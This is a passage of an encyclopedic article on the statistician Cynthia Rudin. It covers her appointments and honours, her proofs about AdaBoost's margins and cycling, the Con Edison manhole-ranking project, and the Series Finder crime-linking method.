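# Cynthia Rudin: her career and work, from Princeton to the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke

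## Education, appointments and honours

Cynthia Rudin is an American computer scientist and statistician at Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. She designs predictive models that people can read and check. Her best-known argument is that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models instead of opaque ones, because readable models are just as accurate when built carefully.

A *model* here is a rule, learned from past data, that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Even a short formula is a black box if it is kept secret. An *interpretable model* is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. A *post-hoc explanation* is a second, simpler account, made afterwards, of what a black box did. A *high-stakes decision* is one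 that can seriously harm someone if it is wrong, such as a decision on bail, a loan or a diagnosis.

If a bank uses a readable points list to refuse someone a loan, the applicant might see two points for a missed payment in the past year and three for debts above half of her income, with refusal at four points or more. She can check each line of her five-point total, and if the missed payment is a clerical error, she can show that her true total is three and that the bank should have lent her the money. If the bank uses an opaque program, she learns only that she was refused. The bank may add a post-hoc explanation, perhaps that her debts were the main reason, but this comes from a second program that estimates how the first one works, and neither she nor the loan officer can tell whether the estimate is right. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026),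 Rudin lists loans with criminal risk prediction and healthcare as high-stakes problems where people wrongly assume that the more complicated model must be more accurate.

### Degrees and posts

Rudin graduated from the University at Buffalo in 1999 with a double major in mathematical physics and music theory. According to a biography from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, she won four prizes for graduating students at Buffalo, one each from the College of Arts and Sciences and the physics, music and mathematics departments. Her lab did research on music much later.

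Rudin took her PhD in applied and computational mathematics at Princeton in 2004, with a thesis on the behaviour of AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. One of her two advisers, Robert Schapire, had done the founding work on boosting, the family of methods that includes AdaBoost. The other, Ingrid Daubechies, was a mathematician known for signal processing who had no background in machine learning. In a later prize announcement from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Daubechies recalled that Rudin "gently but very persistently nudged" her into the field.

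After her doctorate, Rudin held two research jobs. She was a postdoctoral research fellow at New York University, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and an associate research scientist at Columbia University, which is a research staff rank and not a professorship. Amstat News' *Cynthia Rudin*, a profile in the American Statistical Association's magazine, and MLconf's *Dr Cynthia Rudin*, a conference biography, both summarise this period by saying that she "held positions at MIT, Columbia, and NYU". Of these, only the MIT position was a professorship. She joined the faculty of the MIT Sloan School of Management in 2009, five years after her doctorate, and was an associate professor of statistics there by April 2015, when the business-school news site Poets&Quants put her on its list of notable young professors. Poets&Quants' *2015 Best 40 Under 40 Professors* (2015) gave her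 fields of application as healthcare, computational criminology and the reliability of energy grids.

She moved to Duke in 2016, the date given in *Cynthia D. Rudin*, the university's dated record of her appointments. AAAI's announcement gives 2017, but the employer's record is the better authority.

| Years | Title | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Scholar in residence | Computer Science |
| 2016–2019 | Associate professor | Computer Science; Electrical and Computer Engineering; Mathematics; Statistical Science |
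| 2019–present | Professor | The same four departments |
| 2021–present | Professor | Biostatistics and Bioinformatics (under a renamed division since 2022) |
| 2022–2024 | Earl D. McLean, Jr. Professor | Computer Science |
| 2024–present | Gilbert, Louis, and Edward Lehrman Distinguished Professor | Computer Science |

The last two rows are named chairs, which are titles a university gives to professors it wants to honour, usually funded by a donor. The holder keeps the same job, so the McLean and Lehrman chairs are in addition to the 2019 professorship.

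Rudin has appointments in five departments, but an American professor normally has one primary department, which handles matters such as promotion and teaching load. Further appointments may let her teach and supervise students in other departments. The Harvard biography, written while Rudin was still an associate professor, describes her posts in mathematics and statistics as "secondary appointments". A Duke University page for one of its graduate training programmes lists her course Theory and Algorithms for Machine Learning under computer science, engineering and statistics numbers. It also lists independent research under her supervision with the codes of the mathematics department and even of economics, where she holds no post. The arrangement also explains why biographies of Rudin disagree about her title. AAAI's 2021 announcement names four departments and omits mathematics, and Duke's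 own short notices often name only computer science.

At Duke, she directs the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab, formerly called the Prediction Analysis Lab. She was also an associate director of the Statistical and Applied Mathematical Sciences Institute while the lab had its earlier name, according to MLconf.

### Fellowships that paid for work

Rudin has received several fellowships that provide funding and several that are honours. She held a fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF) at New York University, and the NSF later gave her a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty.

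The best-known of these honours is the Guggenheim Fellowship, which Rudin won in 2022. Duke University's *Rudin Wins 2022 Guggenheim Fellowship* (2022) describes the award as unrestricted funding and reports that the Guggenheim Foundation made 180 awards across 51 scholarly and artistic fields from a pool of 2,500 applicants, or about one in fourteen. Rudin's project was a multimedia textbook on machine learning for graduate students and advanced undergraduates. She complained that students encountered interpretability only as a specialised topic, if at all, and she wanted a textbook that put it "front and center".

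It is hard to tell how much the fellowship money added to the textbook, which already had lecture notes, slides and more than 100 videos when she won the award. Three years later, Duke University's *Cynthia Rudin Elected AAAS Fellow* (2025) credits the fellowship with the textbook and lists the same materials. The only new figure is for the videos, which had more than 118,000 views.

### Elected fellowships

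Five learned societies have elected Rudin as a fellow. This kind of fellowship is a rank that a society gives to a small share of its members for their achievements, and it comes with no research money.

Two statistical societies named Rudin a fellow in 2019. The American Statistical Association (2019) named 59 fellows that year and gave no individual reasons. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics named 25 and gave a line on each. Its *Congratulations to the 2019 IMS Fellows!* (2019) cites Rudin's work on interpretable algorithms, on prediction in large medical databases, and on the "theoretical properties of ranking algorithms". Ranking was a large part of her early work, but the citations for her later honours do not mention it. Duke University's *Cynthia Rudin Named IMS Fellow and ASA Fellow* records that both societies inducted their new fellows at the same statistics meeting in Denver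 that July.

AAAI elected Rudin a fellow in 2022, a few months after announcing a prize for her. The two honours are separate, though biographies often mention them together. The Guggenheim Foundation's *Cynthia Rudin* correctly lists them as two.

The two societies that most recently elected Rudin a fellow label their fellows by class year and announce them later. She belongs to the 2024 class of 471 fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the general scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, but Duke reported her election on 28 March 2025. The stated reason was her "outstanding research on interpretable machine learning" and her contributions across many applications.

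She is also a 2025 fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing, as Duke reported on its website in March 2026. Wilde's *Congratulations to 2025 ACM Fellows* gives her citation as "leadership and contributions in interpretable machine learning and societal applications." The class had 71 members, and the ACM set its awards banquet for 13 June 2026 in San Francisco. The society's president described fellows as the top one percent of its membership. The rank is more common in Rudin's department, where nine of the 43 primary faculty are ACM fellows, according to Duke University's *Association for Computing Machinery Selects Cynthia Rudin for Outstanding Achievement*.

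### Prizes

Rudin won the Innovative Applications in Analytics Award in 2013, 2016 and 2019, according to *Cynthia Rudin*, the record of her awards kept by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research and analytics. INFORMS gives the award for putting analytical methods to practical use. Her winning projects concerned manholes in New York City, a clock-drawing test for cognitive impairment, and seizures in intensive-care patients.

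These prizes went to teams. The 2013 award went to two people at MIT, four at Columbia and six at Con Edison, which runs New York's electrical network. Its citation describes the project as the "first major effort" to apply analytics to an electricity distribution grid so that engineers can fix weak points before they fail. But the text opens with "We summarize", so the claim to be first looks like the winners' own description rather than a finding by the judges.

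The INFORMS record also lists several lesser honours. Rudin was a finalist for the Daniel H. Wagner Prize, for applied operations research, in 2017, shared a best-paper award in operations management in 2021, and was twice a runner-up in 2024 for papers on data mining. The record omits the INFORMS Society on Data Mining Prize, which appears in an INFORMS speaker biography, also titled *Cynthia Rudin*, for one of the society's meetings, and in the biography at the foot of AIhub's interview. Both date the prize to 2024 but give no reason for it. There is little cause to doubt the award, but the evidence is thinner than for the others.

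The AAAI Squirrel AI Award for Artificial Intelligence for the Benefit of Humanity, a $1 million prize funded by the online education company Squirrel AI, made Rudin known outside her field. AIhub's *Cynthia Rudin wins AAAI Squirrel AI Award* (2021) reported on 15 October 2021 that she would be its second recipient, and called it the 2022 prize. AAAI presented the award at its 2022 conference, where she gave an invited lecture after the ceremony (AIhub, *#AAAI2022 invited talk*, 2022). The 2021 and 2022 dates given in different sources therefore refer to the same award.

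AAAI's citation honours Rudin for her scientific work on "interpretable and transparent AI systems in real-world deployments", her advocacy for such systems in sensitive areas such as social justice and medical diagnosis, and her example to other researchers. Scientific prizes seldom reward advocacy. Yolanda Gil, who chaired the awards committee, also praised Rudin's "courage in tackling controversial issues".

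Press notices and some of Rudin's own biographies call this award the "Nobel Prize of AI". The comparison is based on the prize money. Gil said that other awards at the million-dollar level are ones like the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the sponsor intended this one to be comparable to the top prizes in older fields. The new award could hardly have matched their standing in its second year. Rudin valued it because, she said, a prize of that size made it clear that AI work for the benefit of society "is actually important".

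In June 2025, Rudin won the John McCarthy Award from the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which runs one of the field's oldest conferences. The award is for established mid-career researchers, typically fifteen to twenty-five years past the PhD; Rudin was twenty-one years past hers. David Blei won it in 2024. Smith (2025) reported in *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2025 award winners* that Rudin was chosen for her "foundational contributions to trustworthy AI", with "field-defining work in interpretable machine ...".

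### Service and outside relationships

Rudin has sat on three committees of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the US government: one on applied and theoretical statistics, one on law and justice, and one on the mathematics of the next-generation electric grid. She has chaired the data mining section of INFORMS and the statistical learning section of the American Statistical Association, and has served on committees for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Institute of Justice. Her publication list at Duke University includes several 2024 papers by the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, among them recommendations on field-testing AI tools used by police and on public reporting about high-risk AI. She has been an associate editor of *Management Science*, the *Harvard Data Science Review* and the *Journal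 of Quantitative Criminology*.

In January 2026, Rudin's Duke University profile, *Cynthia D. Rudin*, listed under "External Relationships" the organisations with which the "faculty member (or a member of their immediate family) has reported outside activities": Keystone Strategy, Inc.; Norton Rose Fulbright / State of Texas; Ten63 Therapeutics; and VerAI.

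## Princeton: how AdaBoost behaves

Rudin's doctoral thesis, *Boosting, Margins, and Dynamics*, was about AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and her adviser Robert Schapire published in 1997 and which became the first boosting algorithm in practical use. AdaBoost often kept predicting new cases accurately long after theorists expected it to start memorising its training data. They attributed this to a quantity called the margin, which AdaBoost tended to make large. Freund and Schapire had not designed it to do that, and nobody knew whether it always reached the largest possible margin until Rudin, working with Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies, proved that it does not.

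### Edge and margin

A *weak classifier* is a simple yes-or-no rule that does slightly better than guessing. A lender predicting who will repay might use "no missed payment in the past year" or "debts below half of income". AdaBoost gives every training example a weight. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. In each round, AdaBoost picks the weak classifier that does best on the weighted examples, adds it to the model, and raises the weights of the examples that classifier got wrong.

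The *edge* of a weak classifier, written r, is the total weight of the examples it gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. A classifier that is right on 70 percent of the weight has an edge of 0.4, and one that does no better than chance has an edge of 0. Each time AdaBoost picks a classifier, it increases that classifier's coefficient in the finished model by ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

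The finished model takes a weighted vote of the weak classifiers, whose shares are proportional to their coefficients and add up to 1. The right answer's lead on a training example is the share of the vote for it minus the share against it. The *margin* is the smallest lead on any training example. If it is above 0, the model gets every training example right. According to margin theory, which Schapire and three colleagues proposed in 1998, a model with a larger margin should make fewer mistakes on new data, other things being equal.

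Experiments suggested that AdaBoost approached the maximum margin if it ran for long enough, and Schapire's group had proved that it always reaches at least half that margin. A full proof was difficult because AdaBoost lowers a different quantity, the exponential loss. Each example adds e^(−lead) to this loss, with the lead measured before the shares are scaled to add up to 1. If a model gets every example right, multiplying all its coefficients by a large number therefore pushes the loss towards zero without changing the margin. The margin also falls in some rounds, so a proof could not assume that it always rises.

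### Following the weights

Rudin's way round this was to set the margin aside and follow the weights on the examples. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2003), in *On the Dynamics of Boosting*, reduced AdaBoost to an iterated map, a rule that turns the weights in one round directly into the weights in the next:

1. Pick the weak classifier with the largest edge, r.
2. Divide the weight of each example it got right by 1 + r.
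3. Divide the weight of each example it got wrong by 1 − r.

AdaBoost is usually described as multiplying the weights by exponentials and then rescaling them to add up to 1. The map doesn't need the second step. The examples the classifier got right hold (1 + r)/2 of the weight and the others hold (1 − r)/2, so dividing the first group by 1 + r and the second by 1 − r leaves each with half. The classifier AdaBoost has just used therefore always has an edge of 0 in the next round.

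It also follows that the weights can never settle if some combination of the classifiers gets every example right. In that case, the largest possible margin, ρ, is above 0. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result from game theory, the best available edge is always at least ρ, so every nonzero weight changes in every round. The most regular pattern the weights can follow is a cycle.

### Three examples, three classifiers

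The smallest interesting case has three examples and three weak classifiers, each wrong on a different example. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire solved it completely in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (2004). All three classifiers start with an edge of 1/3, so the first choice is a tie. Suppose AdaBoost picks classifier 1, which is wrong on example 1. The weight of that example rises from 1/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and the other two weights fall to (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4. Classifiers 2 and 3 then tie in the second round, and in this example AdaBoost picks classifier 2.

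| Round | Weights on the three examples | Classifier picked | Its edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/5, 3/10, 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 1/2, 3/16, 5/16 | 2 | 5/8 |

From the second round on, each new edge equals 1/(1 + r), where r is the edge before it. The edges are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, and they converge to (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which solves r = 1/(1 + r). The weights settle into a cycle of three rounds, in which the values 0.191, 0.309 and 0.5 rotate among the examples. Picking classifier 3 in the second round leads to a similar cycle in the opposite order. The weights approach the cycle quickly, because each round cuts their distance from it to less than 4/9 of what it was.

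In the cycle, all three classifiers have the same edge, so each gets a third of the vote. Two of them are right and one is wrong on every example, so the margin is 1/3. This is the maximum, because giving any classifier more than a third of the vote would lower the margin below 1/3 on the example it gets wrong.

### Where AdaBoost falls short

The counterexample contains the same three-round cycle in a larger problem, with eight examples and eight weak classifiers. The first three classifiers are all right on one example, and the other seven examples form groups of two, three and two. Each of the three classifiers misclassifies one whole group and is right on the others, so each group behaves like a single example. Starting from equal weights, AdaBoost can fall into the cycle and never use the other five classifiers again, which gives it a margin of 1/3. A vote that uses all eight classifiers,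 in the proportions 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, has a lead of 6/16, or 3/8, on every example, which is the maximum margin.

AdaBoost can reach 3/8 on this problem from some other starting values, although Rudin and colleagues remarked that finding such a cycle takes some work. They also suspected that bad cycles might be fairly common in realistic problems, because many large problems reduce to small ones once only the hardest examples and the classifiers in use still matter. They gave no measurements on real data to support this.

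In *Boosting Based on a Smooth Margin*, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2004) replaced AdaBoost's exponential loss with a smooth approximation of the margin, defined as minus the logarithm of that loss, divided by the sum of the coefficients. They derived two algorithms that increase this quantity in every round and provably reach the maximum margin. Both are about as easy to program as AdaBoost.

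The three researchers then asked how far below the maximum AdaBoost can end up. In practice the program that supplies the weak classifiers may return a good one instead of the best one. The usual theoretical condition is only that its edge be at least ρ. Gunnar Rätsch and Manfred Warmuth had proved that even then the margin eventually reaches at least

Υ(ρ) = −ln(1 − ρ²) / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006), in *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv*, proved that this guarantee is the best possible, because AdaBoost's margin can end up arbitrarily close to Υ(ρ). If the largest possible margin is 1/3, the formula gives −ln(8/9)/ln 2, or about 0.170, just over half the maximum.

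Rudin and her colleagues proved that if the edges all stay close to some value r, the margin settles close to Υ(r). In the three-example cycle, the edge is (√5 − 1)/2 and the margin is 1/3, which is exactly Υ of that edge. The worst case arises when every edge is close to ρ, the lowest value the condition allows. To produce it, they had to construct the data specially and pick mediocre classifiers round after round, so 0.170 is a worst-case limit rather than a forecast for ordinary use.

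### Margins and accuracy on new data

A smaller margin does not necessarily mean worse predictions. The eight-example problem is only a table of right and wrong answers, with no new cases for testing predictions. There was also already evidence that the largest margin did not give the best predictions.

In 1999 the statistician Leo Breiman devised arc-gv, an algorithm that differs from AdaBoost by a single line and is designed to reach the maximum margin. It achieved larger margins than AdaBoost but made more mistakes on new data, which should not have happened if margins were the reason for AdaBoost's success.

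Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated Breiman's experiments and got the same result, but also found that arc-gv had used more complex base classifiers. Its decision trees were deeper than AdaBoost's, which made them more prone to overfitting. Rudin and colleagues note that when complexity was controlled, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on the examples overall and generally predicted better.

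This reply defends margin theory using the margins of all the examples. It gives less support to explanations based only on the smallest margin, which is what Rudin's theorems describe.

The 2006 paper, which its authors dedicated to Breiman, also includes an experiment that compares only runs of AdaBoost. Each artificial example was a list of 800 values, all +1 or −1, and the correct label was the majority value among the first 51. Each weak classifier used one value or its opposite as its prediction. Rudin and her colleagues trained AdaBoost nine times on the same 300 examples, for 3,000 rounds each time. In one run it picked the best classifier in every round, and in the other eight it picked the one whose edge was closest to a preset target, which determined the eventual margin. On 10,000 new examples, error fell as the margin increased, and it was lowest for the run that picked the best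 classifiers.

That is good evidence that margin and accuracy are linked when everything else stays the same, but weaker evidence that the margin causes the accuracy. The run with the best classifiers was already more accurate before its margin had settled, so better weak classifiers may improve both.

### How fast AdaBoost converges

Rudin returned to AdaBoost at MIT to study how quickly it lowers the exponential loss. Researchers already knew that the loss converges to its lowest possible value. But without extra assumptions, the best guarantee on speed was so weak that halving the remaining gap could require raising the number of rounds to the fourth power.

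Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire (2011), in *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost*, proved that AdaBoost comes within ε of the lowest loss in at most C/ε rounds, so halving ε doubles the bound. They also showed that no bound can have a better dependence on ε. However, the constant C depends on the data and in bad cases can exceed 2^m for m examples. A second theorem, which does not involve C, shows that AdaBoost comes within ε of the loss of any given combination of classifiers in at most 13B⁶/ε⁵ rounds, where B is the sum of the absolute values of the combination's coefficients. This second result settled a conjecture that Schapire had published in 2010. Both theorems concern the loss and do not guarantee a large margin.

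### Does AdaBoost always cycle?

In the 2004 experiments, AdaBoost's weights settled into a cycle on almost every small random problem. On one problem, however, tiny changes in the starting values led to very different behaviour. In one run, the weights followed a cycle of 14 rounds until round 9,381, left it, and seemed to settle back into it only after more than 13,000 rounds. It was unclear whether there might be a problem on which the weights never settled into a cycle. At the 2012 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked in *Open Problem* whether the weights always converge to a cycle. If they did, researchers could work out AdaBoost's eventual margin by studying only the cycle.

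The answer is no. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, Wang (2026) gives a counterexample with 2,500 examples and eight weak classifiers, which he found with the help of large language models. It combines two small systems, A with four examples and B with five. Each example in the full problem pairs one from A with one from B. Four of the classifiers look only at the A half and four only at the B half, so a round that uses a classifier from one system leaves the other system unchanged. There are 20 possible pairs, and Wang includes each in a different number of copies so that AdaBoost can start from equal weights.

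Each system approaches its own cycle when AdaBoost works on it. The further a system is from its cycle, the larger its best edge, so AdaBoost works on whichever system is further away, and neither can fall far behind. It works on one system at a time, in bursts of five rounds, and each burst brings that system closer to its cycle by a nearly constant factor.

Suppose that a burst halved A's distance and cut B's to a third. After m bursts on A and n bursts on B, the distances stay comparable only if 2^m stays comparable to 3^n. No power of 2 equals a power of 3, so under any repeating pattern of turns one system would fall further and further behind. The pattern can therefore never repeat. The factors in Wang's systems are different but have the same property. The share of bursts that go to A tends to an irrational number, about 0.4026, whereas a repeating pattern would give a fraction such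 as 2/5. Each burst also switches its system between two states, so the weights never settle into a cycle.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key technical arguments, over 133 prompts and about 64 hours of response time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and criticised successive versions and proposed new directions. Wang decided which directions to follow, resolved ambiguities, refined the arguments and verified the result. He reports that reviewing the proof took longer than producing it with the models. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, substantially simplified the solution. Computer algebra programs checked the finite calculations, including the first 140 rounds, in exact arithmetic.

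Wang acknowledges that the practical consequences are small, because he built the problem for this purpose and AdaBoost may still cycle on most data that people use. Schapire and Indraneel Mukherjee, Rudin's co-author on the convergence paper, gave him feedback on the solution. Rudin does not appear to have commented on it publicly.

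## New York and MIT: from manholes to scoring systems

Rudin took up machine learning because she wanted to predict the future, and Vladimir Vapnik's book on statistical learning theory convinced her that she could. In *Rage Against the Machine Learning*, an interview on the podcast Stats + Stories, she recalled being attracted by the idea that an algorithm learns better from data if its designer limits what it can learn. Her interest was theoretical at first, and her first work after her thesis was on the mathematics of ranked lists. She began building simple models only when she applied those lists to New York's manholes.

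### Ranking for a crew with little time

A repair crew with thousands of manholes to inspect needs the most dangerous ones first, and the order of the rest hardly matters if nobody will ever inspect them. Standard ranking methods count mistakes equally wherever they fall in the list, but Rudin's P-Norm Push penalises those near the top most heavily. She presented an early version in 2006 and the full one in *The P-Norm Push* (2009).

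The method learns from past cases of two types, here manholes that caught fire (positives) and manholes that stayed quiet (negatives). It gives each manhole a score f and ranks them from highest to lowest. For each quiet manhole, it counts the burning manholes ranked at or below it, raises that count to a power p, and adds up the results:

Σₖ (number of positives i with f(xᵢ) ≤ f(xₖ))^p, summed over the negatives k.

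A lower total is better. Suppose four manholes burned and three stayed quiet:

| Ranking, from the top | Counts for the quiet manholes | Total at p = 1 | Total at p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet, fire, fire, fire, fire, quiet, quiet | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 256 |
| fire, fire, quiet, quiet, fire, quiet, fire | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 33 |

The first ranking is better at p = 1, and the second is much better at p = 4. A crew with time to open two manholes would find two dangerous ones with the second ranking and only one with the first. With time to open four, it would find three with the first ranking and two with the second. The right p therefore depends on how far down the list the crew will get.

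Rudin also gave an example of how much more heavily the penalty weighs errors near the top of a list. With eight items and p = 4, swapping two neighbours at the bottom raises the total penalty from 33 to 34, while a similar swap near the top raises it to 98.

Counts are hard to minimise directly because they jump whenever two items change places. The P-Norm Push replaces each count with a sum of exponentials, Σᵢ e^(−(f(xᵢ) − f(xₖ))), which is never smaller than the count and changes smoothly. The resulting problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. With p = 1, the objective is the same as that of RankBoost, a ranking algorithm related to AdaBoost. Rudin's theory implies that larger values of p require more training examples, because most of the penalty then comes from a few cases at the top.

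### Con Edison's manholes

Con Edison's low-voltage cables run under every street in New York, and its workers reach them through manholes. The insulation on a cable can break down over months or years and ignite. Gas can also build up under a solid manhole cover until it explodes. In 2004 the company began inspecting manholes before they failed and started working with Columbia University to find out whether its records could predict failures. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (*The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*) that at the time about 1 percent of Manhattan's manholes had a fire or explosion each year.

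Nobody had kept the power company's records with prediction in mind. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes more than 220,000 records of Manhattan cables that enter 53,000 manholes. Some of the project's data went back to the 1880s. Several departments kept their own cable tables, and many of the company's databases had no unique identifier for each manhole.

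Rudin, Waltz and colleagues needed several rounds of corrections to work out which cables entered which manholes, according to *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (2012). A direct match worked for only about half of the cable records. The team then made the spellings consistent, checked neighbouring blocks in case a clerk had entered the wrong one, and chose the nearest possible manhole when one end of a cable was still uncertain. This raised the share of matched records to about three-quarters. But about 5 percent of the matched cables were too long to be real, so the team used those to look for further errors.

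The best record of past fires was the company's trouble tickets, which dispatchers typed in shorthand while they directed repairs. They had written "service box", a small type of manhole, in at least 38 ways. To locate an event, the team compared the street address on the ticket with the manhole number and discarded the match if the two locations were more than 200 metres apart. The tickets also had a code for the type of trouble, but it was a poor guide to how serious an event had been. The team got better results from the text, using clues such as the length of the ticket and any mention of cable sizes, which suggested that a crew had replaced a cable.

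The resulting model was a simple weighted sum of facts about each manhole, such as its number of past events, and the P-Norm Push set the weights. The team first tried to predict events about 60 days ahead, as the engineers had suggested, but insulation fails too slowly and irregularly for that, so they settled on a year.

### The neutral cables

One early model relied on the number of neutral cables in a manhole. When Rudin's team showed it to Con Edison, the engineers said something had to be wrong, because neutral cables do not carry current and should not predict fires. They could not say what the mistake was, and the team took a few months to find it.

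Rudin and colleagues explain the cause in the 2012 paper. After a serious event, crews often replaced cables and added neutral ones. The cable table showed the grid on one recent date, so it included neutral cables that crews had installed after the fires the model was learning to predict. A high share of neutral cables was therefore a sign that a manhole had already had a fire, and was of little use in predicting another.

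Rudin has called this a flaw in the database, though every entry could have been correct on the day of the snapshot. Nobody could tell what had been in the manhole before the fire. A test on the same historical data could easily have missed this problem, because the neutral cables would have "predicted" those fires very well. The engineers noticed it because they could see which facts the model used.

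Rudin says this project led her to interpretable models. She told AIhub in 2026 that she had first tried a black box, but "it was a disaster" because it recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the engineers could help her correct the models and the data, and the models became much more accurate than the black boxes had ever been. She told Quanta Magazine that she was already doing interpretable machine learning, "though I didn't know that at the time".

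The 2012 paper supports only part of this story. In it, Rudin and colleagues confirm the problem with the neutral cables and describe the final model as one engineers could understand and troubleshoot, but they give no figures comparing a black box with a simple model on the manholes. They write that the choice of algorithm was not the main reason for success, and that any reasonable algorithm would work well once the data were in good shape. So the black box may have failed because Rudin tried it on worse data. The project is good evidence that readable models help people find errors, but it does not show that a simple model would have beaten a black box on the same cleaned data.

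A later project paper, *Modeling Weather Impact on a Secondary Electrical Grid* (Wang, Passonneau and colleagues, 2015), compares a simpler model with a more complex one, but for a different purpose. The simpler model is a single logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, and the other includes the weather in a more elaborate way.

### How well the ranking worked

The most recent test in the 2012 paper was in the Bronx. The team ranked the borough's 27,212 manholes using a database that contained nothing from 2009, then checked which ones had serious events that year and found 18.

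| Part of the ranked list | Manholes | Share of the 18 with serious events |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 2,721 | 8 (44 percent) |
| Top 20 percent | 5,442 | 10 (about 55 percent) |

A random ranking would put about two of the 18 in the top tenth, with roughly a one in 6,000 chance of putting eight or more there. The ranking was clearly useful, but 18 events are too few to measure precisely how useful. Even in the top tenth, only about one manhole in 340 had a serious event that year, so Con Edison could use the list to decide where to inspect first but not to predict that a particular manhole was about to explode.

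Engineers also wanted to know why a manhole ranked where it did, so the team built a "report card" that collected the data on any one manhole and listed the reasons for its rank. Studying a single manhole had previously taken days.

Con Edison used the predictions to prioritize repairs. The researchers also worked on where to put vented manhole covers, which let gas escape so that some manholes smoke instead of exploding. The company planned to spend $52.8 million on these covers from 2013 to 2017. Rudin and her colleagues found that replacing the oldest cables first would not be the best strategy, because age was not the most important predictor of failure.

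The yearly ranking treated a manhole's risk as fixed, although a recent event might raise it temporarily. *Reactive point processes* (2015) describes a follow-up model in which each event raises a manhole's risk and the effect then fades. The researchers tested it on Manhattan's 53,000 manholes for every day of 2010. They compared it with a Cox model, a standard statistical method that they used to represent long-term risk. The new model was competitive, which suggests that the effects of past events wear off.

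### Finding burglaries by the same people

At MIT, Rudin again worked with people who knew the problem better than she did. Dan Wagner of the Cambridge Police Department came to the university for help finding crime series, sets of crimes committed by the same person or group. If detectives can link two burglaries, evidence from one may help them solve the other. According to Stats + Stories, the police rejected several of the researchers' ideas before one worked.

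Rudin and her doctoral student Tong Wang, with Wagner and his colleague Rich Sevieri, described the result, Series Finder, in *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime* (2013). It starts with a few burglaries that an analyst suspects are related and looks for others that belong with them. For each pair of crimes, it measures how similar they are in details such as location, time of day and means of entry. It then combines these similarities into one number:

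similarity of crimes i and k = Σⱼ λⱼ ηⱼ sⱼ(i, k) / Σⱼ λⱼ ηⱼ.

Here sⱼ is how similar the two crimes are in detail j. The weight λⱼ reflects how useful that detail is for crime series in general, and Series Finder learns it from series that police analysts have already put together. The weight ηⱼ is specific to the series under investigation and larger when the crimes already in it are alike in that detail. If the first few burglaries all involved a forced back door but happened at different hours, means of entry will count for more and time of day for less.

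Series Finder adds the most similar crime, recalculates the specific weights and repeats the process until adding the next candidate would leave the crimes in the series not similar enough to each other. It can therefore follow the habits of one group of burglars without assuming that every group shares them.

The researchers tested the method on about a decade of Cambridge burglaries by giving it a few crimes from a known series and checking whether it found the others. It did better than standard clustering methods, which group similar crimes without learning from past series. However, the researchers judged the results against the analysts' groupings, and analysts can be wrong about who committed a burglary.

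Rudin also described a blind test in which the program found series that had taken the police a long time to find. In one case, it joined two series that the police had thought were separate. The burglars had apparently taken a break from mid-December to late January. She didn't say how many links were correct or false, so her account shows that the program could help but not how often it was right.

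### Patternizr and its critics

Rudin's team put the code online. She told Stats + Stories that a few years later they learned New York's police were using it in Patternizr, a program that suggests which other crimes might belong to the same series. Alex Chohlas-Wood and E. S. Levine, who developed Patternizr at the department, described a version in 2019 that is quite different from Series Finder. It compares crimes using random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and it learned from the department's past series. Like Series Finder, it learns what makes two crimes similar, but a detective cannot follow a random forest as easily as a short weighted sum.

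The Associated Press reported in 2019 that, in the department's tests, Patternizr fully reconstructed about a third of past crime series and at least part of about 80 percent. Its developers left out suspects' race and used only rough locations to reduce the chance that the program would link crimes because of who lived in an area. The New York Civil Liberties Union wanted independent researchers to audit such systems before the police used them. The department had been using Patternizr for more than two years when it publicly disclosed the program.

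A common objection to police software is that police find more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on their records sends them back to the same neighbourhoods. Rudin agrees that this is a serious problem with no easy solution, but says that linking specific crimes is a different task from deciding where to patrol. The distinction is fair, since Series Finder links past burglaries and does not predict new ones, but bias is still a risk. If analysts were quicker to link crimes when they suspected certain people, a program trained on their work could repeat the habit, and one false link could make someone a suspect in several burglaries.

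### Points that a doctor can add up

Rudin's other main project at MIT was on *scoring systems*, models that add up a few whole-number points and convert the total into a risk. Doctors have long used such scores because they can calculate them without a computer. Experts often chose the points by judgement, or fitted a statistical model and rounded its coefficients to whole numbers.

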